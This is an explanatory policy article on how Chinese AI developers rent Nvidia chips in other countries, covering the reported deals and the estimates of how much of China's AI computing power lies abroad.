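# Offshore computing power and national AI capability: who should be credited with chips used across borders

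## How does an AI developer use computing power in another country?

Offshore compute is processing power that an AI developer gets from chips outside the country where it has its headquarters. Chinese companies rent American-designed chips in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Japan and elsewhere, and American companies build or lease data centres in the Gulf, Europe and Asia. Much of this is remote access, in which the developer's engineers use the chips over a network and never possess them.

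Using computing power in another country makes national AI strength harder to compare. A count of chips by territory credits Malaysia with machines that a Beijing company may be using to build its next model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compares countries by the large AI machines on their territory, notes that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since customers can reach many of these machines through the cloud. Ownership is not a more reliable guide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, distinguishes the compute that leading developers use from the compute they own in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

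### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at once. The best known come from the American company Nvidia, whose H100 appeared in 2022. One chip is too slow to build a large model, so data centres wire thousands of them together into a cluster. During training, the cluster processes a huge body of text, images or code and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Engineers can store these weights as files and copy them. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank report, arithmetic speed typically limits training, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its own memory, more often limits inference.

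Since fleets mix many kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. This method compares specifications on paper, which can be misleading. The H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts for only about 0.15 H100e. But *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that the H20 may outperform the H100 at inference because of its high memory bandwidth.

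US export rules use a different rating, total processing performance (TPP). The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025); the bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because datasheets count each step as two operations. Spheron, a company that rents out AI chips, lists the fastest H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which already includes the doubling, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. A TPP of 4,800 is enough to put a data-centre chip in the strictest control category. TPP also adds up across chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim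 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the remote-access rule of November 2026 applies above a total of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s.

### Whose data centre is it?

A single rented cluster can involve half a dozen countries. The host country is where the data centre stands. The building and the chips inside it may have different owners. An operator runs the data centre or the chips and sells access; an operator whose main business is renting out AI chips is known in the industry as a neocloud. The tenant is the customer who rents the space or the computing power. A chain of holding companies may own the tenant, and the company at the top of that chain is the ultimate parent.

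In practice, different parties can hold these roles. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a fund that signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. A director of a Malaysian family office put in $5 million. The chips therefore belonged to a pool of investors with no AI business of its own. It can be just as hard to assign a data centre to one country. DayOne runs data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Japan, Finland and elsewhere. According to Asia Times, it began in 2022 as the Singapore-based international arm of GDS, a large Chinese data-centre company that still holds 25% of it.

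The new US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), classifies a customer renting computing power by where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Kuala Lumpur subsidiary of a Beijing firm therefore counts as Chinese under the rule.

### Renting, reserving, building, buying

The simplest option is to rent chips by the hour from a cloud provider, drawing on a pool shared with other customers. This suits experiments and small jobs. A large training run needs thousands of chips without interruption for weeks, so the developer signs a contract for a reserved cluster, a fixed block of servers that nobody else can use during the term. Chinese companies typically lease from non-Chinese owners and operators, according to *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times story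 republished in The Irish Times.

A bigger customer can have an operator build a cluster for it alone. The operator buys and legally owns the chips, but it buys them because the tenant has committed to the capacity, and the tenant's needs shape the cluster's size and design. A developer takes on the most when its foreign subsidiary buys chips and installs them in its own building or a rented hall. Industry experts told Asia Times that Chinese firms in Southeast Asia both buy computing power and install their own server cabinets. For Chinese-owned companies, though, export law applied to buying chips before it applied to renting them. Even before November 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, shipping advanced chips to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent required a licence.

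Smugglers ship chips into China, where the buyer holds and runs them, whereas rented chips stay in Malaysia or Japan. ChinaTalk therefore counts smuggled chips as part of the stock inside China and remote access as a separate item. Nvidia does not service smuggled clusters, so the buyer has to find other engineers when something breaks. A developer renting chips can call the operator for help, but also depends on the operator's goodwill.

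### A training run from a distance

Suppose a company in Beijing has reserved a cluster in Malaysia. Its engineers prepare the training data and test the training program on a small scale in China, then move the data to storage beside the Malaysian chips. After that, they control the work over the network, which takes very little traffic. They log in, send a job (the program, plus settings such as how many chips to use) and watch the logs for faults.

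The chips in a cluster exchange enormous amounts of data. In one standard arrangement, data parallelism, many chips or groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work through different shares of the data. After each step, which may last a second or a few, they combine their adjustments so that all the copies stay the same. Chips sit idle while they wait for results from other chips. The cluster saves the weights at intervals so that a breakdown does not wipe out the whole run's progress, and at the end the engineers copy the final weights home.

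Moving data abroad is usually invisible, but in a case Huang and Lin reported in June 2025, engineers carried it by plane. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer, which Huang and Lin do not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, or about 2,400 chips if each server had eight, a common configuration. Before the trip, staff in China had spent more than eight weeks optimising the data and adjusting the program, because they expected major changes to be hard once the data had left the country. The engineers returned with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's parameters.

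The company had used the same data centre in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. Late that year, Nvidia and its vendors began stricter audits of who was using the chips, and the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as parent. The drives had travelled in one piece of luggage the year before, but the engineers now spread them over four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs. Much of this account comes from unnamed people involved in the operation, though the ownership details come from a corporate registry document. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), an AFP story, reports that the Malaysian government was checking the account a week later.

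The engineers flew the data in suitcases because they reckoned that sending it over the internet could take months. That is right for a slow connection. Eighty terabytes is 640 trillion bits, which takes 74 days to send at 100 megabits a second. At 10 gigabits a second it takes under 18 hours, so a company with a good international connection could have sent the data over the internet instead.

Sending the trained model back is easier than sending the data out, because the model is much smaller than the data used to train it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a report in the Chinese business magazine Caijing on the growing risks of using Southeast Asian compute. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits, and sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about 37 minutes.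 Two bytes per parameter would double the time. Real connections seldom reach their rated speed, but even at a tenth of it, sending the one-byte version would take a little over six hours.

### Does distance prevent large training runs?

ChinaTalk says Chinese developers probably cannot use remote chips for large-scale training "due to latency requirements", meaning limits on the delay before a signal arrives. A reader disputed this in a comment below the article, writing that the delay between China and a foreign data centre should not prevent training or be the main barrier to most inference, and that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data probably matter more.

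Distance usually matters little to a developer training a model on chips in another country. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal from Beijing needs at least 22 milliseconds to reach Kuala Lumpur, some 4,350 kilometres away. That delay is negligible when starting a job that will run for weeks. Chips in the same cluster exchange data that cannot wait that long, but those exchanges are as fast in Malaysia as they would be in Beijing. *CrossPipe* (2025), a paper on training across data centres, puts the delay between neighbouring clusters at up to 10 microseconds. The signal from Beijing takes more than two thousand times as long, but it is not part of the training loop.

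Latency does matter if a developer splits one run across distant sites, such as between chips in Malaysia and chips in China. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), from the fibre maker Corning, warns that the delay between data centres only tens to hundreds of kilometres apart can significantly reduce the share of time that chips spend computing. ChinaTalk has a point if it meant that China cannot combine its scattered foreign chips into one machine.

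Training a model across distant data centres is becoming more practical. *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (2025) cites a project that linked data centres in two Chinese cities more than 1,500 kilometres apart to train a model of over 100 billion parameters. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps before sharing its updates. In simulations, the method described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism. But a 100-billion-parameter model is much smaller than Kimi K3, and a developer that can get enough chips in one place still has good reason to keep the training run there.

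For inference, how far away the chips can be depends on how long the user will wait. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) examines a demanding set-up in which separate sites share the work of producing an answer. With relaxed response-time targets, signal travel accounts for less than 2% of the wait for the first piece of output, even over 4,000 kilometres. With a target of 40 milliseconds, the sites have to be in the same metropolitan area. These results are calculated and have not yet been confirmed by measurement, but they are consistent with the view that most uses could tolerate the distance.

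People in the industry describe mostly legal and commercial obstacles. Chinese tech companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so training that customises a model on a Chinese client's own records has to stay in China, insiders told the Financial Times in a story carried by The Irish Times. That restriction does not cover text from the public web. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists several problems with renting: small allocations, queues, little freedom to customise the system, dependence on the operator's schedule, and cross-border latency. The article does not explain how latency would slow a run, and it says that a developer that rents enough systems may train "without much hassle".

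### Training abroad, running the model at home

Chinese companies routinely work around these constraints with an approach that data-centre people quoted by Caijing call 外训内推, roughly "train outside, infer inside". The developer trains on powerful chips abroad, copies the weights back and serves its Chinese users from data centres in China. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of GDS, told Asia Times that a Chinese company cannot import the chips, but it can export its data, train the model and import the result. Wojtaszek also sits on the board of DayOne, which sells data-centre space in the region, so he has an interest in this practice continuing.

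Training models abroad and running them at home suits the chips that China has. Experts told Caijing that the country has plenty of low-end and mid-range compute but a persistent shortage of the high-end compute that very large training runs need. Inference can run on weaker chips because an operator can spread separate requests over many groups of them, and Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips for it. Running inference in China also keeps users' requests inside the country, in line with the data rules.

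DeepSeek, by contrast, was training its models in China in late 2025, using Nvidia chips it had amassed before the US bans and help from Huawei engineers, according to the Financial Times report in The Irish Times. Alibaba and ByteDance also ran some of their inference abroad, for customers outside China. When a developer trains a model abroad and brings it back to China, it needs the foreign cluster only until the model has been copied. If the cluster's operator then closes the account, it can stop the next training run, but the developer can keep running the finished model in China.

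## Which Chinese developers have used chips abroad, and how were the deals arranged?

INF Tech, Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot AI come up repeatedly in reports about Chinese developers renting Nvidia chips outside China. The deals are deliberately hard to trace. According to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, the companies that buy the chips rarely name their Chinese clients, and the clients avoid being linked to the deals even where the rules allow them. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people and documents that reporters have seen, with occasional loan filings and public accusations by officials.

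Nearly all the chips in these cases are from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. The B200 is the standard Blackwell chip, and the B300 is a later version. The GB200 and GB300 pair these chips with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors, usually in a rack of 72 AI chips. By Nvidia's specifications, each of these AI chips does about 2.3 to 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100. Shipping them to China without a US licence has always been illegal (*Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg story in The Business Times, 2026).

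Before November 2026, Chinese companies could also legally rent such chips inside the United States. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Tan (2026) suspects that some did, though there is much less information about this than about rentals in third countries. Tan attributes the preference for third countries to Washington's greater legal and practical power to collect intelligence within its own borders.

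### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes its business as AI for finance and health. It is far smaller than the other four companies, but its route to the chips is the best documented, because a Wall Street Journal investigation published in November 2025 traced them from Nvidia to the tenant.

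INF Tech uses Nvidia chips in Indonesia over the network. The machines belong to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres then sold Indosat 32 GB200 racks for around $100 million, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. At 72 chips a rack, that is 2,304 chips, or about $43,000 per chip, including its share of the rack.

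Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech as the customer, according to Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen*, a summary of the same investigation. A register of owners or a map of data centres would list these chips as Indonesian, but Indosat might never have bought them without a customer in Shanghai.

The seller, Aivres, also has a Chinese connection, because the Chinese company Inspur owns a third of its parent. The US government put Inspur on a trade blacklist in 2023, alleging that it had worked on supercomputers for the Chinese military. Aivres is based in the United States and can still do business with Nvidia.

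The chips stayed in Indonesia, which is why the lawyers in Tom's Hardware's account considered the arrangement legal. PC Gamer's headline wrongly describes them as making "their way to China". Other coverage of rented chips contains the same mistake, which makes leasing harder to distinguish from smuggling.

INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells could be used to train a model like DeepSeek's V3 from scratch, as well as to fine-tune existing models. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and says the job took about 2.8 million chip-hours. INF Tech's cluster is worth about 5,800 H100e, so it could do the same work in roughly three weeks if the software used the chips equally well. The unnamed company whose engineers flew hard drives to Malaysia had about as many chips as INF Tech. Tan argues that INF Tech has enough chips to fine-tune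 a frontier model (adapt it with some further training) but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one, which may be true for the largest models of 2026.

### Tencent in Japan and Indonesia

Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, according to Tan. Those chips provide about 34,000 H100e of computing power, nearly six times as much as INF Tech's cluster.

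Tencent's contract works out at $80,000 per chip. If the chips ran continuously, that would be about $3 an hour for each chip over three years, or about $1.80 over five. The price per chip is nearly twice what Indosat paid for its racks, but the comparison is rough because the deals involve different machines and Tencent's rent presumably also covers a building, electricity, staff and the provider's profit. Still, Tencent is paying enough to buy a cluster, and it will not own the one it is renting when the contract ends.

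A second deal, reported a year later, would give Tencent access to 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, or about 15,000 H100e. The supplier is Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power for AI and has about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, including Tencent and ByteDance. *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) is a short summary of a Financial Times report that relied on unnamed sources for the Indonesian deal, and the summary site files the story under "Rumor". The report appeared after the US government had announced its new rule on remote access, so it is better evidence of what Tencent had arranged than of what Tencent will be able to use.

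In this second deal, a British company leases American-designed chips to a Chinese customer, and the machines are to run in Indonesia. The Japanese deal is simpler because the provider is in an allied country and, as far as Tan's account goes, so are the chips. Tencent does not need to hold any chips itself in either deal.

### ByteDance and Alibaba in Malaysia

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, are the developers mentioned most often in general accounts of offshore training. Tan writes that both "seem to have primarily relied" on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. This is uncertain because neither company has published where it trains its models. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Chinese technology groups were training models in the region, but much of its account came from industry insiders.

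Malaysia is the most likely place to find Chinese developers using chips abroad. Satariano and Wu (2026) report in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*, a New York Times story published in Portuguese, that American and Chinese technology giants are investing billions of dollars in huge data centres there. Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, had under 400 megawatts of contracted data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and has since passed 2,300, according to Structure Research figures cited by Caijing.

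Press reports name Oracle, in Johor, and Aolani Cloud, a regional provider, as ByteDance's suppliers in Malaysia. Oracle is headquartered in the United States and must obey American law wherever its data centres are. The US government has less control over a foreign neocloud, although it depends just as much on American chips. Nscale, a British company, also supplies ByteDance, but the $3 billion total for the Nscale deals covers several customers, so ByteDance's share is unclear.

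According to documents that Bloomberg reviewed and The Next Web describes, Alibaba uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based neocloud. Alibaba deals with Megaspeed through a Singaporean shell company, which is controlled by a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns. Alibaba and Megaspeed either declined to comment or did not respond.

These documents are stronger evidence than an anonymous remark because they record who owned what. They do not show how many chips Alibaba used or which models it trained on them. The existence of a shell company also does not prove that anyone deceived the operator, although Caijing notes that a company could break US rules by hiding its real controller behind an overseas shell and giving a provider false documents. The ownership chain that Bloomberg traced does not show what Megaspeed knew about its customer.

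The company in the suitcase case also worked through a local entity, hoping to attract less scrutiny. Alibaba may have done so for the same reason, or to limit its liability, as large groups often do with subsidiaries. Either way, the operator's customer list would show a Singaporean name.

### Moonshot and the chips in Thailand

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it, and it scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 22 July, within a week of the release, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made two separate accusations against the company on X.

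Kratsios made two accusations against Moonshot AI. The first was distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" for K3, he wrote in a post quoted in *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, a Reuters story in The Standard. The second concerned chips. He wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to *White House* (Stan, 2026), an article in The Next Web that draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

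Kratsios claimed less than most retellings suggest. He named K3 when describing the distillation, but wrote only that the chips in Thailand had "likely" been used to train Moonshot's models, without specifying which. The headline on Stan's article nevertheless says Moonshot used banned chips "for Kimi K3". Kratsios also wrote, in one sentence, that Moonshot had acquired servers and that it had accessed chips in Thailand. Reuters combines the two claims, so that Moonshot seems to have used the acquired servers in Thailand. The distinction matters because acquiring the servers would have required an American licence, whereas renting time on someone else's generally did not. The Next Web's later article keeps the claims separate and describes the remote access as going through an unnamed party in Thailand.

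Kratsios did not name a data centre or operator, or say how many chips were involved. A South China Morning Post report, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026), notes that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and the public evidence about the chips is no stronger. The claim carries some weight because a named official with access to intelligence has put his reputation behind it. By contrast, when the administration alleged in February that DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's most advanced chips, Reuters could quote only an unnamed senior official. Outsiders cannot check either statement.

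The White House announced its conclusion while the Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules, was still investigating. According to The Next Web, Kratsios had not coordinated the post with the department. That same week, a BIS spokesperson confirmed a formal investigation into whether firms such as Moonshot were accessing advanced American chips, as Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. An administration official said discussions about adding Moonshot to the department's blacklist were preliminary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote publicly that he was considering both a blacklisting and sanctions.

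Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded" and added that China respects intellectual property.

The foreign ministry's answer the next day was less direct. The official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 23, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), shows that an AFP reporter asked about the charge that Moonshot had covertly copied an American company's model. Lin replied that China's AI development comes from "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology", and that China opposes "politicizing and instrumentalizing trade and tech issues". Neither the question nor the answer mentions chips or Thailand, so Lin's reply is neither a denial nor an admission that Moonshot used GB300s there.

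### Moonshot's other attempts to get chips

Later reports make it easier to believe that Moonshot depends on foreign compute in general, though they do not confirm the Thai claim.

In early November 2026, Moonshot AI was in talks with at least one European data centre to lease clusters of 8,000 or more AI chips, according to a CNBC report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) also describes an attempt to get remote access to Nvidia chips held in Europe. Moonshot wanted the capacity mainly for inference, although it also asked about training. Chinese developers usually do the reverse, training models abroad and running inference in China. Moonshot may have wanted the chips to serve customers outside China, as Alibaba and ByteDance have done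 with some of their foreign capacity.

The same month, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre after the United States announced its rule on remote access, according to two unnamed people cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the price per chip in Tencent's Japanese contract, $150 million would rent roughly 1,900 chips, so the deal was probably closer in size to INF Tech's cluster than to Tencent's. The Business Times summarises another report, also from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing access. If that is right, Moonshot was already using a lot of foreign compute.

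A deal for chips inside China shows the questions about sourcing and licensing that a company can avoid by renting abroad. In August 2026, Moonshot signed a contract to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China, according to financing documents seen by Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The servers' owner was Lingmeixin, a Beijing firm that says online that it distributes DJI drones. Lingmeixin had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. The documents do not show how that company got the servers, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained an American licence.

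Moonshot's rent was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million per server. Bloomberg estimates that this is about 350% above the going rate in the United States. If each server has the usual eight chips, Moonshot would be paying about $250,000 per chip, three times what Tencent agreed to pay in Japan. The two contracts may run for different periods, so this ratio is only a rough guide, but Bloomberg's comparison with US rates also suggests that Moonshot's rent was high.

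Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the owner of the servers and took no part in the financing. Nvidia said the firms involved are not its customers and get no support from it. Super Micro, which made the servers, said it does not do business with those firms.

Lingmeixin used its contract with Moonshot, along with the servers, as security for a 200 million yuan bank loan. Loan documents are usually good evidence because lenders have reason to check them, but a borrower also benefits from listing a well-known tenant, so Moonshot's denial may be true. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Someone may have corrected an error or removed an embarrassing name.

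### Megaspeed: a landlord under investigation

Megaspeed, Alibaba's supplier in Malaysia, is also the company most strongly suspected of smuggling. Alice Huang founded it in 2023. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation and later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. American authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips bought for one country to another.

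Renting chips abroad is a different business from diverting them to China. When BIS's enforcement arm began its review in the summer of 2026, it made one list of countries with black markets that move chips into China and another of countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely. Megaspeed raises both issues. A neocloud with Chinese tenants has an ordinary commercial reason to order large numbers of chips for Southeast Asia. If it, or someone it sells to, wanted to send some of them on to China, Nvidia couldn't tell from the original orders.

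A rack that Alibaba is using in Malaysia cannot also be in Shanghai, so Alibaba's rental is some evidence that at least part of Megaspeed's hardware is where it should be, though it is not evidence about the rest.

In November 2026, Bloomberg used loan filings to trace Blackwell hardware to a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project, which has ties to Huang and Megaspeed. Shanghai Shuoyao had offered hardware as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and the documents included the serial number of a GB300 rack. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Kezhan's lender was a finance-leasing firm owned by a local government agency in Shanghai, and Kezhan's parent company is in Tokyo.

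*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the serial number in the filing to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. This makes the filing harder to dismiss than a borrower's description alone, even though Nvidia's chief executive once claimed that these systems were too big to smuggle (a full GB300 rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms).

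There is good evidence that at least one Blackwell rack reached a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed's founder, but it is still only a suspicion that Megaspeed put it there. The rack could have come through another buyer, and Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". One rack holds 72 chips, a small number for Megaspeed, which is Nvidia's biggest customer in the region. The loan was more than four times the roughly $3 million that Indosat paid for each of its GB200 racks, so either the collateral included much more equipment or the rack was worth far more in Shanghai than in Jakarta.

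### How the deals compare

The table also gives the chip counts in H100e. It includes the Qingyang servers for contrast, although they are inside China.

| Tenant and place | Chips | Approximate H100e | Supplier | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | about 2,300 GB200s | 5,800 | Indosat | Wall Street Journal investigation, as told by PC Gamer |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 34,000 | Japanese cloud provider | Tan's account of the deal |
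| Tencent, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 | Nscale | Unnamed sources, via AIAIAI.FYI |
| Alibaba, Malaysia | number unclear | – | Megaspeed | Documents Bloomberg reviewed, via The Next Web |
| Moonshot, Thailand | GB300s, number unclear | – | unnamed party | Named official, no published evidence, via Stan |
| Moonshot, Europe (enquiry) | 8,000 or more | – | at least one data centre | CNBC report, via Tom's Hardware |
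| Moonshot, Qingyang (disputed) | about 256 B300s | 600 | Lingmeixin | Loan documents Bloomberg saw, via Stan |

In the foreign deals where the supplier is named, a company from outside China contracts with the developer or its intermediary, and the developer uses the chips remotely. The suppliers are a national telecoms company, a Japanese cloud provider, a British start-up, and a Singaporean neocloud barely three years old. Few of them would have had much use for thousands of Blackwell chips without a large outside customer.

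Tencent's Japanese cluster has more than six times as many chips as INF Tech's, and the two would suit different work. Yet even INF Tech's cluster totals about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold for the new US rule. A tenant would reach that threshold with just over four GB200 racks.

Contract length is harder to compare, because the price of a deal often becomes public without its term. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. A training run takes weeks or months, so a customer that signs for that long is planning to train several generations of models at the same site. The customer also takes on a risk the owner would normally bear, since today's chips will be well behind the best ones long before the contract ends. A long commitment makes it easier for the supplier to borrow money for the hardware.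 Lingmeixin did this on a small scale in Qingyang when it pledged its supposed contract with Moonshot to a bank.

None of the five tenants could have bought the same chips without a licence, because the requirement already applied to Chinese companies abroad as well as at home. President Trump cleared exports to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, but said Blackwell sales would not be allowed. Tencent could presumably have afforded to buy 15,000 chips, so its rental looks like a substitute for a purchase that the law ruled out. INF Tech, a start-up with less money, might well have rented its 32 racks even if Nvidia had been free to sell them to it.

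## How much of China's computing power is abroad?

Three of the clusters that Chinese developers rent abroad have reported chip counts, one used by INF Tech and two by Tencent. Together they have about 55,000 H100e. Analysts estimate that Chinese developers rent around a million H100e outside China in total. Most of that total comes from guesses about the size of known clusters and an allowance for clusters that nobody has found. The rented computing power is 23% or 36% of all the computing power Chinese developers can use, according to the two main estimates, and anything from a fifth to a half is plausible.

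### ChinaTalk's count of chips

In April 2026, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk tried to count every chip China had obtained by any route and estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100e.

| Route | H100e | Range | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Epoch AI's sales data |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | An outside estimate for 2024, a simulation for 2025 |
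| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and Epoch AI's data |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | A simulation using press reports and tender documents |

Rented chips are the largest category, at 36% of the total, but Zakaria trusts that estimate least. The estimate for legal purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies whose filings show roughly what they sold. The main doubt about Chinese-made chips is whether they reach their advertised speed. Huawei's chips make up about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in that category.

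Zakaria estimated the number of rented chips with a Monte Carlo simulation, a way of adding up quantities that nobody knows exactly. Each cluster gets a range of possible sizes. A program picks a size at random from each range, adds up the sizes, and repeats this many times (200,000 in Zakaria's similar simulation of smuggling). The middle result is the estimate, and the spread of the results gives the range around it. INF Tech's cluster has a narrow range because its chip count is public. The biggest variable is ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor. Zakaria also gave ranges to Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and to the chips Chinese companies rent in American, European and other Asian data centres.

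The simulation also uses a multiplier to account for rentals that no reporter or researcher has discovered. Suppose the known clusters came to 700,000 H100e. If they were 70% of the real total, the multiplier would be about 1.4 and the total 1 million. If they were half, the multiplier would be 2 and the total 1.4 million. This is the weakest assumption in the count, because neither information about the known deals nor more runs of the simulation can show which multiplier is right. The multiplier can also only raise the total, while problems with some reported deals should lower it. Press reports often give a cluster's planned size, and a deal can fall through, as Moonshot's did in Indonesia.

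Zakaria gets a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for the grand total by adding the low ends of the four categories' ranges, then the high ends. If the four errors are independent, they are unlikely all to go the same way, and the range narrows to roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. The share abroad is still very uncertain. With the other three categories at their central values, rented computing power would be 25% of the total if it were 600,000 H100e and 50% if it were 1.8 million.

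The choice of unit matters almost as much. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e despite their strength at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, the share rented abroad would fall from 36% to 25%.

### Working back from demand

Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, in a companion ChinaTalk article that bases its estimate on the work the chips do. The two did not compare numbers until both had finished. Corvino estimated that inference for chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and similar uses keeps 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Demand for inference falls at some hours, so Corvino assumed that 55% of inference chips are busy at any moment, which implies 431,000 installed. Training needs about 128,000 more, for a total of about 558,000.

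The last step allows for chips in transit, in reserve or in clusters that are still starting up. Corvino assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are doing anything at a given moment:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The 20% comes from conversations and figures others have proposed. At 10% the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

This last step also seems to count idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips idle in quiet hours and training chips waiting between runs. By Corvino's own figures, about 271,000 H100e are in use on average, 237,000 for inference and some 34,000 for training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million.

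So the agreement between the two articles is weaker support than it looks. They also measure slightly different things. Corvino describes the final figure as the chips China has installed, while more than a third of Zakaria's total is in other countries. Corvino acknowledges that both articles may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

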